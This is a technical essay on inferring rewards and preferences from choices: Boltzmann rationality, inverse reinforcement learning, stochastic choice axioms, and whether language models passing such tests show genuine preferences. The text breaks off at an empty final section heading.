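Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from its behavior. Because agents make mistakes, most IRL methods assume some form of noisy optimality, usually Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, an agent takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value times a rationality parameter. This is softmax with values in place of logits. If we apply it to a language model, we can always find a reward that explains the model's text perfectly, even if the model has no goals. The fit is therefore evidence about the model's goals only if we limit the possible rewards in advance.

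### From behavior to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward. Writing the reward function can be hard even when people find the task easy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations of the task and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

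Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the Boltzmann assumption as

p(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(d))

where r(c) is the reward of option c, β is the rationality parameter, and the sum runs over all the options d. The parameter β is the inverse of temperature. At zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worst.

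Suppose a visitor can walk across a carpet or take a detour whose extra effort lowers their reward by 1 point. Either they don't mind stepping on the carpet, or doing so lowers their reward by 3 points. With β = 1, they take the detour with probability 0.27 if they don't mind and 0.88 if they do. If we initially consider both possibilities equally likely and then see a detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they mind to 0.77, and another detour raises it to 0.91. With β = 0.1, one detour would raise it only to 0.54, because such an erratic visitor often takes the detour even if they don't mind the carpet.

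The options can also be implicit. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue, so switching it off is evidence that the robot's planned route had a low reward. They warn that an analyst who guesses the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward.

### Single steps and whole answers

When a task takes several actions, as most do, the Boltzmann assumption has two versions. The first applies softmax at each step to the optimal action values. An action's optimal value is the total reward the agent would get by taking it now and acting perfectly from then on. The second applies softmax once, to whole sequences of actions, or trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced this second version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

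The versions can differ even when every answer is equally good. Suppose a model can reply "Tea" and stop, or start with "Iced" and continue with "coffee" or "water", and all three answers have the same reward.

| Rule | Tea | Iced coffee | Iced water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax at each step | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Softmax over whole answers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the stepwise version, "Tea" and "Iced" have the same optimal value, so each has probability 1/2, and the two iced drinks have probability 1/4 each. If we take iced water off the menu, the odds of tea to iced coffee fall from 2:1 to 1:1. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore fails between whole answers, although it holds between the tokens at each step. With softmax over whole answers, the odds are 1:1 on both menus.

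A program that writes one token at a time can still follow the whole-answer rule if it replaces the optimal values with soft values. With β = 1, the soft value of an unfinished text is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the possible next tokens, where Q is a token's reward plus the soft value of the resulting text. "Iced" leads to two answers, so its soft value is higher by log 2 (0.69), and it gets probability 2/3. Gleave and Toyer prove that this method always reproduces softmax over trajectories if each action has only one possible result. Text generation meets this condition if the model is the only writer, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

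The condition fails when a user or a web page supplies part of the text. Softmax over trajectories then makes the agent seek risk. Say one action earns 1 point for certain and another earns 3 or −3 points with equal chance. Weighting each trajectory by its probability and the exponential of its reward gives the gamble a probability of 0.79, because the exponential of 3 is so large. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the version that Gleave and Toyer explain, averages over the chance outcomes before applying softmax, which gives the gamble a probability of 0.27.

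A language model's temperature setting is not the inverse of β for whole answers. In the earlier city example, the model writes "New" with probability 0.6, followed by "York" or "Jersey" with equal probability, and otherwise writes "Boston". If the reward of each city is the logarithm of its probability, softmax over whole answers with β = 1 gives the same probabilities. Doubling β raises Boston's probability from 0.40 to 0.47, but halving the temperature lowers it to 0.31. Near temperature zero, the model always starts with "New", even though Boston is the most probable answer.

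### Deriving softmax without noisy utilities

Independent Gumbel noise in the utilities gives softmax, but several other derivations keep the utilities fixed.

One uses the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. Jeon and colleagues suppose that a person's reward falls short of the best available by a certain amount on average, and that we know nothing else about how they choose. Entropy is −Σ p(x) log p(x). Maximizing it with the average reward fixed requires

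−log p(x) − 1 + β r(x) + λ = 0

for every option x. Here β and λ are the multipliers for the two constraints, that the average reward has the given value and that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for p(x) gives softmax. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the average shortfall is 0.425, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and β is 1.

In IRL, the rewards themselves can come from such multipliers. The analyst describes behavior by features, such as time spent on the carpet, and looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy whose average features match the demonstrations. Each feature has a multiplier, which the algorithm raises if the demonstrations contain more of the feature than the current policy produces and lowers if they contain less. Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret the multipliers as reward weights, because the resulting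 equations resemble those for planning. An analyst with no theory of the agent's goals would get the same multipliers by using this method only to summarize the data.

Softmax can also describe someone for whom precise choices are costly. In Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, a person picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ [u(x) p(x) − c(p(x))]

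where c is a cost function. If c(p) is p log p divided by β, the result is softmax. Other costs give other rules, which generally violate IIA. The cost may represent the care needed to avoid mistakes, but Fudenberg and colleagues also show that the same formula fits someone who is unsure of their own utilities and randomizes to guard against the worst case. They cite experiments in which people seem to have randomized on purpose.

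Attention takes effort too. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study a person who doesn't know the payoffs and must decide how much to find out. The best strategy produces a generalized softmax that depends on the payoffs and the person's prior beliefs. According to an earlier version, McKay and Matejka (2011), it reduces to ordinary softmax if the options look equivalent beforehand.

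The most recent derivation comes from Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Under standard expected utility theory, choosing at random among some actions is worth the average of their values, so an agent never gains by randomizing. Many reinforcement learning algorithms nevertheless add a bonus for entropy. Pitis reconciles the two by applying the standard theory only to chance events in the environment and giving separate axioms for the agent's own choices. Better actions must be more probable, and improving an action must not lower the value of the menu. There are also two versions of IIA:

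- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.

With at least three actions, the condition on odds already leads to softmax. Suppose the odds are a function ψ of the difference in value. Multiplying the odds of tea to coffee by those of coffee to juice must give the odds of tea to juice, so ψ(d)ψ(e) = ψ(d + e), and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The condition on menu value then produces the entropy bonus. The value of a menu must be

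V = (1/β) log Σ exp(β q(a))

where q(a) is the value of action a. This equals the average value of the agent's choices plus their entropy divided by β.

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. With β = 1, two drinks worth 1 each make a menu worth 1.69, and a third drink worth 1 raises it to 2.10. This is hard to accept if the third drink is an identical cup of tea. Pitis calls the condition on menu value a strong assumption on which much of the result depends, and says the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable in itself. The axioms are meant as rules for designing agents, so they are not evidence about why existing agents choose at random.

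| Derivation | Why choices vary | What a low β means |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | Utilities fluctuate | Large fluctuations |
| Maximum entropy | Not specified | A large average shortfall in reward |
| Cost of control | Precise choices are costly | A high cost of precision |
| Rational inattention | Information is costly | A high cost of information |
| Pitis's axioms | The agent values being able to choose | A high value placed on choice |

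All five mechanisms can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so we can't infer from a good fit to softmax why someone's choices are random. For a language model that answers immediately, random token sampling is enough to explain the randomness, without assuming noisy utilities, limited attention or a preference for having options.

One more derivation applies directly to how developers train language models. In training on human feedback, they commonly maximize a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage. Pitis gives the ideal result as

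p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(β q(a))

where p₀ is the reference model's probability and q is the reward. Suppose the reference model prefers tea to coffee by odds of 4 to 1, and the reward for coffee is higher by 1. With β = 1, training reduces the odds to about 1.5 to 1. Tea still has the higher logit although coffee has the higher reward. Even after perfect training, then, the logits would not rank answers by reward.

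### What behavior leaves undetermined

We can infer only the product of the reward scale and β from choices. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so, as Pitis notes, we can't determine the right temperature without first fixing the scale of the rewards. In the portfolio experiments, an extra percentage point of return moved Gemma 4's log odds about 37 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. Gemma's reward may depend more strongly on returns, or its choices may be less noisy, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

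Different rewards can also produce the same policy. Under softmax over whole answers, only the total reward of each answer matters, up to a constant added to all of them. A reward of 5 for the first token of an answer leads to the same text as a reward of 5 for the last token. Even if a model did maximize a reward, we couldn't tell from its text which token earned it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the most common models of behavior, including perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality.

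These results assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, biases included. Someone who always orders tea could have any of these combinations:

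| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Tea is the best drink | Picks the best option |
| Tea is the worst drink | Picks the worst option |
| All drinks are equal | Orders tea whatever the reward |

Any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. More observation doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know what the agent would do in every situation.

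Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange combinations, because trivial explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program also determines the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. Adding a few lines to a program for the behavior is enough to produce a trivial explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.

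A realistic account of a person is probably longer because it has to describe their biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We can't even use simplicity to determine whether the person likes tea, since reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pick the worst option adds almost nothing to the program's length.

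The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are longer, but they don't prove it. They conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that these can't come from observation alone. They suggest that people can judge one another's preferences because they share such assumptions.

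Their theorems cover agents that don't randomize, but the sign ambiguity also affects softmax. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as utilities of −2, −1 and 0 with β = −1. Treating the higher logit as the preferred answer therefore assumes that β is positive.

### Log-probability as a reward

For any language model, the reward for adding a token can be defined as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With β = 1, the soft value of a text one token from the end is then the logarithm of the sum of the next-token probabilities, which is zero because they add up to one. Repeating this calculation backward gives a soft value of zero for every earlier text too. The maximum entropy policy for this reward therefore picks each token with exactly the model's probability.

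The logarithm trick for a single menu also works for every prompt at once, because each prompt is a separate situation with its own rewards. It works even for an untrained network, and more prompts can't contradict it, because an unrestricted reward function gains new free parameters with each prompt.

A restricted reward can fail to fit the data. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that the reward of a holiday plan depends only on its price, length and risk, and that the three weights are the same in every prompt. With one hundred pairs of plans, those three weights must account for 100 log odds. The researcher can fit the weights on some pairs and predict the rest, ideally with different wording and destinations. Buchanan and Foster's utility for portfolios was a reward of this kind, and it fit randomly chosen pairs much less well than pairs selected to make the estimates precise.

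If the reference model is available, a researcher could try to remove its forecasts by subtracting its log-probabilities from the trained model's. Under the formula for training on human feedback, the difference is β times the reward, plus a constant for each prompt. But the subtraction gives some "reward" for any two models, even untrained ones, so it needs the same restriction and the same test on new prompts.

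### Similar options

Boltzmann rationality has the same problem with duplicates as Luce's rule. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined 91 percent of the probability and the distinct response 9 percent.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose as the Boltzmann model predicts. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a route around it. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group had the same left route but three similar routes on the right. If all the right-hand routes are as good as the original one, the model predicts that 23 percent of this group will go left, but 41 percent did.

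Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, in which the probability of a route x is proportional to

exp(r(x)) / Σ s(x, y)

where s(x, y) measures how similar x is to route y and the sum runs over all the routes, including x. Three nearly identical routes each have a sum of about 3, so together they count as one. LESS predicts that 47.5 percent will still go left, and the data did not differ significantly from this, whereas they did differ from the Boltzmann prediction. The second group had only 37 people, so the experiment is better evidence against the Boltzmann model than for LESS in particular.

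The choice of model affects the rewards we infer. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer from the two-route group that the left route is worth 0.10 less than the right one. From the four-route group, the same analyst would infer that the left route is worth 0.73 more than an average right-hand route, although the left route is the same in both groups. More generally, Bobu and colleagues found that with Boltzmann inference we learn too little from demonstrations that resemble many alternatives and too much from unusual ones.

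In a comparison of LESS with the Boltzmann model, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The researchers inferred rewards by comparing each demonstration with a random sample of alternative movements. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results across samples of up to 100 alternatives if the researchers used one demonstration at a time, but the Boltzmann model was more consistent when they pooled all the demonstrations.

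If the analyst counts the paraphrases as identical, LESS would give the distinct response half the probability among the eleven responses. The analyst has to decide which features make two texts similar, and a different decision would lead to different rewards. As with the definition of an option, it is safest to make this decision before looking at the results.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The Boltzmann model treats human mistakes as random, so using it to infer rewards makes systematic mistakes look like preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that no practical model of human behavior will be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. They cite an experimental study in which wrong models led to large reward errors, though these shrank as the models became more accurate. They also cite work showing that assuming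 the wrong set of options is sometimes catastrophic.

Position bias in a language model is a mistake of this kind. Suppose a model is indifferent between tea and coffee but adds 1 to the log odds of whichever comes first, and the prompts always list tea first. It picks tea 73 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 compares the hypothesis that the drinks have equal rewards with the hypothesis that tea's reward is higher by 1. After 100 answers, the data will typically favor the false hypothesis by more than 10,000 to 1, and further answers will make the analyst more confident in it. Listing the drinks in both orders and including a term for position would correct this error, but the analyst must already suspect that position matters to do this.

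## How often arbitrary probabilities would pass

Passing a test is evidence of a preference only if arbitrary output would usually fail it. Some of the conditions in earlier sections are easy to pass by luck, and a chooser that ignores the options can satisfy all of them.

### Three options

Suppose we draw a probability at random for each pair among tea, coffee and juice, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The three majorities can fall into eight equally likely patterns. Two are cycles, so weak stochastic transitivity holds three quarters of the time.

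A random utility model (RUM) requires the probabilities of choosing tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea to sum to between 1 and 2, a condition called the triangle inequality. If the three probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum is below 1 or above 2 with probability 1/6 each, so the inequality holds two thirds of the time.

The moderate and strong forms also depend on the sizes of the majorities. When there is no cycle, the majority between the top and bottom drinks is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. The moderate form rules out the smallest, so random probabilities pass it 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time. The strong form requires the largest, so they pass it 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 of the time. Luce's product rule requires an exact equality, which random probabilities satisfy with probability zero.

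| Condition | Passes, drawn from 0 to 1 | Passes, drawn from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | 75% | 75% |
| Triangle inequality | 67% | 100% |
| Moderate form | 50% | 50% |
| Strong form | 25% | 25% |
| Product rule | 0% | 0% |

The triangle inequality can't fail when all three probabilities are between 1/3 and 2/3. We therefore learn nothing from testing the RUM on three pairs if the chooser is always close to 50–50.

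The product rule is also easier to pass in practice than its zero pass rate suggests, because any practical test must allow some error. If the odds may miss the rule by a factor of up to 1.65 in either direction (0.5 in log odds), about 13 percent of triples drawn from 0 to 1 pass, as do about 78 percent of triples drawn from 0.4 to 0.6.

Adding the menu of three makes the RUM test much harder to pass by luck. If the probabilities on that menu are a for tea, b for coffee and c for juice, regularity requires the probability of choosing tea over coffee to be between a and 1 − b, a range of length c. The ranges for the other two pairs have lengths a and b, so all three pairs pass with probability abc. If every division of probability among the three drinks is equally likely, this averages 1/60, compared with 2/3 for the pairs alone.

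### Larger sets

With n options, there are n! rankings and 2^(n(n − 1)/2) patterns of majorities. The share of random patterns that match a ranking falls quickly:

| Options | Patterns without a cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 0.24% |

Biologists already compare their results with such rates. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* tests whether female fish choose transitively among three males more often than the 6 times in 8 expected by chance. Even if every fish does so, the result is significant at the 5 percent level only with at least 11 fish. For a language model, a single set of six options without a cycle would reach the same level.

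The moral-principles study by Wasson and colleagues tested 60 sets of seven principles. If the majorities had been random, the expected number of sets with a single ranking would have been about 0.14, but the models produced a single ranking in 36 sets. Their answers were clearly not arbitrary, although the order of the stories could account for some of the rankings.

Including more options can also strengthen the evidence against a RUM in tests on larger menus. Chang and colleagues reanalyzed the choice overload data using random subsets of 12 options plus a default option. The p-values for the full set of 25 were in or below the lowest quarter of the p-values for the subsets, so the evidence against a RUM was usually weaker with fewer options.

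The chance rate also depends on how researchers score a test. Buchanan and Foster count a triple only if the first two comparisons point the same way, so random choices pass half the time instead of three quarters. Song and colleagues, in their study of 20 models, add versions of the weak form with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 because they consider a probability near one half ambiguous. Under the 0.9 version, if A beats B and B beats C at least 90 percent of the time, A must beat C at least 90 percent of the time.

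They describe these versions as more demanding. But random triples pass the 0.75 version 78 percent of the time and the 0.9 version 95 percent of the time, because few triples have two majorities large enough for the condition to apply. One of Wasson and colleagues' tests requires every pair to have a 90 percent majority and the majorities to form a ranking. Only 0.6 percent of random triples would pass it.

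### Passing without a ranking

A chooser that always answers 50–50 satisfies all three forms of transitivity, as well as the triangle inequality and the product rule. If it also splits its choices evenly on larger menus, it satisfies regularity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Such a chooser may be indifferent between the options or may not have processed them at all.

A rule that always picks the first option produces the same figures once we average over both orders. On larger menus, shuffling the list gives every option an equal share, so the rule fits a RUM perfectly. A weaker position bias can fail the same test, as in the earlier example of a bonus for the first drink. A model that ignores the options can therefore look more consistent than one with fixed utilities and a moderate bias.

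When answers from both orders are pooled, a rule of always choosing the first option can even produce strong evidence for a mixture of rankings. In their benchmark of Llama models, Song and colleagues collected ten answers per pair in each order and combined them. A first-option rule would choose each gamble in exactly ten of the 20 answers. They report that only about 5 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five options fit a mixture of rankings, but almost all of the sets that could plausibly produce ten out of 20 on every pair do fit one. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the data would favor a mixture over the unconstrained model by about 19 to 1, and they count anything above 3.16 to 1 as substantial evidence. For the weak form, the ratio would be 1 to 1, which is no evidence either way.

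Researchers therefore need to report the two orders separately and compare them. These three choosers all have a pooled probability of 0.5 or more for tea over coffee, but only the last one reliably favors tea:

| Chooser | Tea listed first | Tea listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the first option | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Favors tea | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

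Analyzing each order by itself is not enough, since position bias alone can produce a perfect ranking. The ranking has to survive the swap.

If a model's answers to the two orders were unrelated coin tosses, it would pick the same position both times in half of the pairs. Buchanan and Foster found a rate of 42 percent for portfolios of about equal utility, which is not far from chance, and individual models ranged from 27 percent (Gemma 2) to 59 percent (Llama 3.1 70B). When one portfolio was clearly better, the rate was zero, which arbitrary output could not match.

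### How many answers a test needs

Testing IIA means comparing odds between menus, and odds are hard to estimate when one option is rare. With n answers and a probability p of choosing the first of two options, the standard error of the log odds is about

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

Suppose an added option shifts the log odds by 0.5, roughly the largest shift that a single ordinary label caused in the classifier Jev. For the shift to equal two standard errors, each menu needs about this many answers that choose one of the two original options:

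| Probability of the more popular option | Answers per menu |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 3,200 |
| 0.999 | 32,000 |

*Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) reports that Luce made a similar calculation in his 1959 book and concluded that a reliable test of IIA would need samples of several thousand. He suggested getting samples that large from perception experiments.

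Ahn and colleagues propose testing Luce's rule with average choices when options are described by numbers, such as a portfolio's return and risk. Under the rule, the average choice from three portfolios must lie on the straight line between the third portfolio and the average choice from the first two. Averages have bounded variance, whereas the variance of estimated odds can be arbitrarily large.

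The advantage is smaller than it seems when one option is rare, because the change to detect is also smaller. If the odds between two portfolios fall from 99 to 1 to 60 to 1, their average moves by only about 0.6 percent of the distance between them. Detecting a shift that small still takes thousands of answers.

Buchanan and Foster read the open models' scores directly, which took only one pass through the network per prompt and avoided sampling error. They had to sample the other models, and with 20 answers per prompt, even an unbiased model could look biased. If it chose between two identical portfolios with probability 0.5 each, its answers would rarely split exactly ten to ten, and its average reflexivity score would be about 0.82 instead of 1. Sampling error can't explain the scores of the Claude and GPT models, which were all below 0.08.

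When sampling is necessary, as it is for models that reason before answering, Buchanan and Foster advise starting with a broad set of pairs and then concentrating on those near indifference, where each answer gives the most information about the utilities. Position also matters most for these pairs, so the second round needs to present each pair in both orders too.

### Distance instead of a p-value

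Real choosers are unlikely to satisfy an equality such as IIA exactly, so a large enough sample will reject it. Suppose two options are about equally popular and adding a third changes the odds between them by 2 percent. With a million answers per menu, that change would be about seven standard errors from zero. If the third option instead changed the odds by a factor of 2.7, the change would typically be only 1.6 standard errors from zero with 20 answers per menu. A significance test would reject IIA in the first case but not in the second, although the second violation is much larger.

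When we read scores directly, the p-value is meaningless because there is no sampling error. Any difference beyond rounding is a violation, and only its size is useful to measure.

Inequalities such as the triangle inequality are different, because a chooser well inside the permitted range will keep passing as the sample grows. But a chooser at exactly 50–50 is on the edge of what the three forms of transitivity allow. Ignoring ties, its sampled majorities will form a cycle in about a quarter of all triples and violate the strong form in about three quarters of them, however many answers we collect.

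*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, a study of how roundworms choose between odors, offers a way to handle such borderline cases. For each triple of odors, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of preferences from the range of measurement error and classified each set. This gave them the probability that the triple was strongly, moderately or weakly transitive, or intransitive, instead of a single classification.

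The size of a violation also depends on the measure. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) proposes an index based on thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, an option counts as acceptable if its probability is at least half that of the most popular option on the menu. The index is the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 at which the acceptable options are the best ones under some transitive ranking, which may leave some options unranked.

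They compare it with the swap index of Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester. When every menu is a pair, the swap index finds the ranking that fits best and adds up the probabilities of choosing the lower-ranked option. For the three pairs among tea, coffee and juice, the measures give:

| Chooser | Average gap from 50–50 | Distance to the nearest RUM | Threshold index (1 is best) | Swap index (0 is best) |
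|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows one ranking | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cycle with majorities of 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.49 |
| Cycle with majorities of 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The coin tosser gets the best possible score on the threshold index and the worst possible on the swap index. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend the first result because a person who is indifferent between two options can reasonably toss a coin. They object that the swap index can rate a chooser with a clear cycle as more rational than a nearly indifferent one without a cycle, as it does in the table.

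Their own index can rise as choices become more random. The careless tea drinker, who picks at random three times in ten, scores 0.95. Picking at random seven times in ten would lower the score to 0.90, but picking at random every time would raise it to 1. A high score is therefore evidence of a preference only if the choices are also far from 50–50 and stay that way when the order changes.

Ok and Tserenjigmid also reject distance to the nearest RUM as a measure of individual rationality, because it treats every RUM as fully rational. They give the example of a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a committed Republican or a committed socialist. The politician's behavior fits a RUM exactly, but most people would call it inconsistent. They also object that the distance is too hard to compute for large data sets, but this objection is much weaker now that Chang and colleagues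 can compute it for 18 watches in minutes.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was significantly closer to a RUM than GPT-6 Luna in that experiment, but a model that divided its choices evenly among the watches on every menu would have a distance of zero. DeepSeek may therefore have more consistent preferences, or its choices may just be closer to even. We can't tell which from the distances alone.

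## Does satisfying the axioms show a preference?

Whether a language model that satisfies the axioms has preferences depends partly on what "preference" means. If a preference is just a consistent pattern in choices, the model has preferences. If it is a mental state that explains choices, satisfying the axioms is only weak evidence, because people often violate them and systems without preferences can satisfy them. In one large experiment, promising models the outcomes they ranked highest did not improve their writing.

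### How much a pass can show

The argument from axioms to preferences runs as follows:

1. A system with preferences satisfies the axiom.
2. A system without preferences rarely satisfies it.
3. This model satisfies it.
4. Therefore, this model probably has preferences.

The premises can have exceptions. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has preferences by the ratio of two pass rates, the rate for systems with preferences and the rate for systems without them. Suppose we start with a probability of 10 percent:

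| Pass rate with preferences | Pass rate without preferences | Probability of preferences after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 45% | 30% | 14% | 8% |

In the last row, neither result changes our opinion much. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because that would require a collection of systems already known to have or lack preferences. The best we can do is look at people, who everyone agrees have preferences, and at systems that few people think have any.

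### People often fail

People can have preferences and still violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, adding an inferior laptop to the options can draw buyers to a similar but better one. These buyers clearly prefer the better laptop and would be annoyed to receive the other.

Transitivity also fails, though less often. Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalyzed the choices of 26 people in two gambling experiments. Four of them violated weak stochastic transitivity even though their choices fit a random utility model (RUM), and seven violated the moderate form. At least one of the experiments used gambles designed to produce cycles, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday choices.

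Language models can also score higher than people on consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. A score of 1 meant that the choices never contradicted one another, and a score of 0.95 would mean that the contradictions disappear if we count only 95 percent of each budget as available. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in each of four areas, including food and financial risk, which was higher than people scored in similar experiments. If consistency measured how far a chooser has preferences, GPT-3.5 would have them to a greater degree than we do. Andrews adds that the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that richer settings might be harder to pass.

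If we weakened the first premise to say that a system with preferences satisfies the axiom when one option is clearly better, people would mostly pass. But so would all twelve models in the portfolio experiments, which always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and so would a spreadsheet that compares return and risk.

### Consistent totals from inconsistent choosers

Choice probabilities can fit a RUM perfectly even if nobody behind them maximizes anything. Caliari and Petri illustrate this with diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs:

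| Menu | Chicken lover | Steak lover | First switcher | Second switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Chicken | Steak | Steak | Chicken |
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Chicken |
| Steak, frogs' legs | Steak | Steak | Steak | Steak |

The first two diners each follow a ranking, but the switchers don't, because each switches dishes when frogs' legs appear on the menu, despite never ordering them. A restaurant with equal numbers of chicken lovers and steak lovers sells the same dishes from every menu as one with equal numbers of the two switchers, so we can't tell from its sales records which group it serves.

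The balance has to be exact in this example. If 51 percent of diners choose chicken from the first two menus, at least 2 percent must be chicken lovers. Other cases allow some imbalance. With three options, Caliari and Petri's general condition is that, for every option, the probabilities of choosing it from the three menus that contain it add up to at most 2. If this holds, the choices could come from a group in which nobody follows a ranking.

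The café customer with weights of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice meets this condition. The total for tea is 1/2 + 3/5 + 3/4 = 1.85, and the other two are lower. So choices that satisfy Luce's rule exactly could come entirely from choosers who maximize nothing. For the careless tea drinker, the total for tea is 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.5, so at least half of any group that produces those probabilities must follow a ranking. In general, choosing the same option often and consistently is better evidence of a ranking than fitting a RUM perfectly. With any number of options, a group with no maximizers is possible whenever no ranking in the RUM has a probability above 1/4.

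For a single language model, the "group" is the set of random numbers the sampler might draw. Whether the answers follow a ranking depends on the type of sampler.

Under Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure, some RUMs are as irrational as a chooser can be, while Luce's rule always gets the top rating. This is consistent with the café example, because Ok and Tserenjigmid judge the pattern of probabilities, whereas Caliari and Petri ask what each chooser would do on every menu. A researcher who calls a model rational therefore has to say which standard they mean.

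### Passing by getting the facts right

A balance that tips toward the heavier of two objects gives transitive results, because weights are ordered. Likewise, a model that knows the populations will never answer in a cycle on the city-population task from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

A model's answers can satisfy the axioms without showing a preference even when the model makes errors. Suppose a model estimates the logarithm of each city's population with independent standard Gumbel noise and names the city with the highest estimate. Its answers follow Luce's rule, with each city's population as its weight. It names a city of 8 million over a city of 2 million 80 percent of the time, and the odds between them stay at 4 to 1 however many other cities are on the list. The model satisfies every axiom in the earlier sections, and its fitted "utility"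 for a city is the logarithm of the city's population, but this doesn't suggest that it likes large cities.

The paper is careful to use "preference" to mean only that a model's choices look as if they came from orderings, without claiming anything about the mechanism. Including factual tasks as a control was also a good decision. If a model is as consistent about populations as about jokes, its consistency about jokes could come from knowledge of which jokes people tend to find funny rather than from a sense of humor.

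Researchers could test that explanation by asking a model which of two drinks it prefers and, in a separate prompt, which is more popular. If both questions produce the same ranking, knowledge of popularity is enough to explain the answers. If the rankings differ, popularity can't be the whole explanation, though some other fact might be.

Prediction raises a similar problem for the second premise. A program that predicts one customer's orders perfectly is exactly as consistent as the customer. The combined choices of many customers who each maximize utility also fit a RUM. The program's ranking belongs to the customers, since replacing their order history with someone else's would change it. A sentence in the prompt can likewise change a language model's ranking by assigning the model a role. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed throughout a test, since it isn't clear that a model should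 give the same answers as a weather forecaster and as an investor. This makes the test of consistency fairer, but if the model passes, we may learn more about the role than about the model.

A model can also pass because its developers trained it to, in which case a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Andrews proposes penalizing violations of such axioms in training, since a program can compute them from the model's answers without human feedback. Buchanan and Foster have already raised a model's IIA score by penalizing changes in the odds.

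The penalty is attractive because, by representation theorems, choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a utility function, fits them. A model that satisfies the axioms therefore can't fail any further test of that kind of rationality on the same data. But, as Andrews stresses, the theorems don't restrict the objective, which could be profit, cruelty or the size of cities.

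### Preference as a pattern in choices

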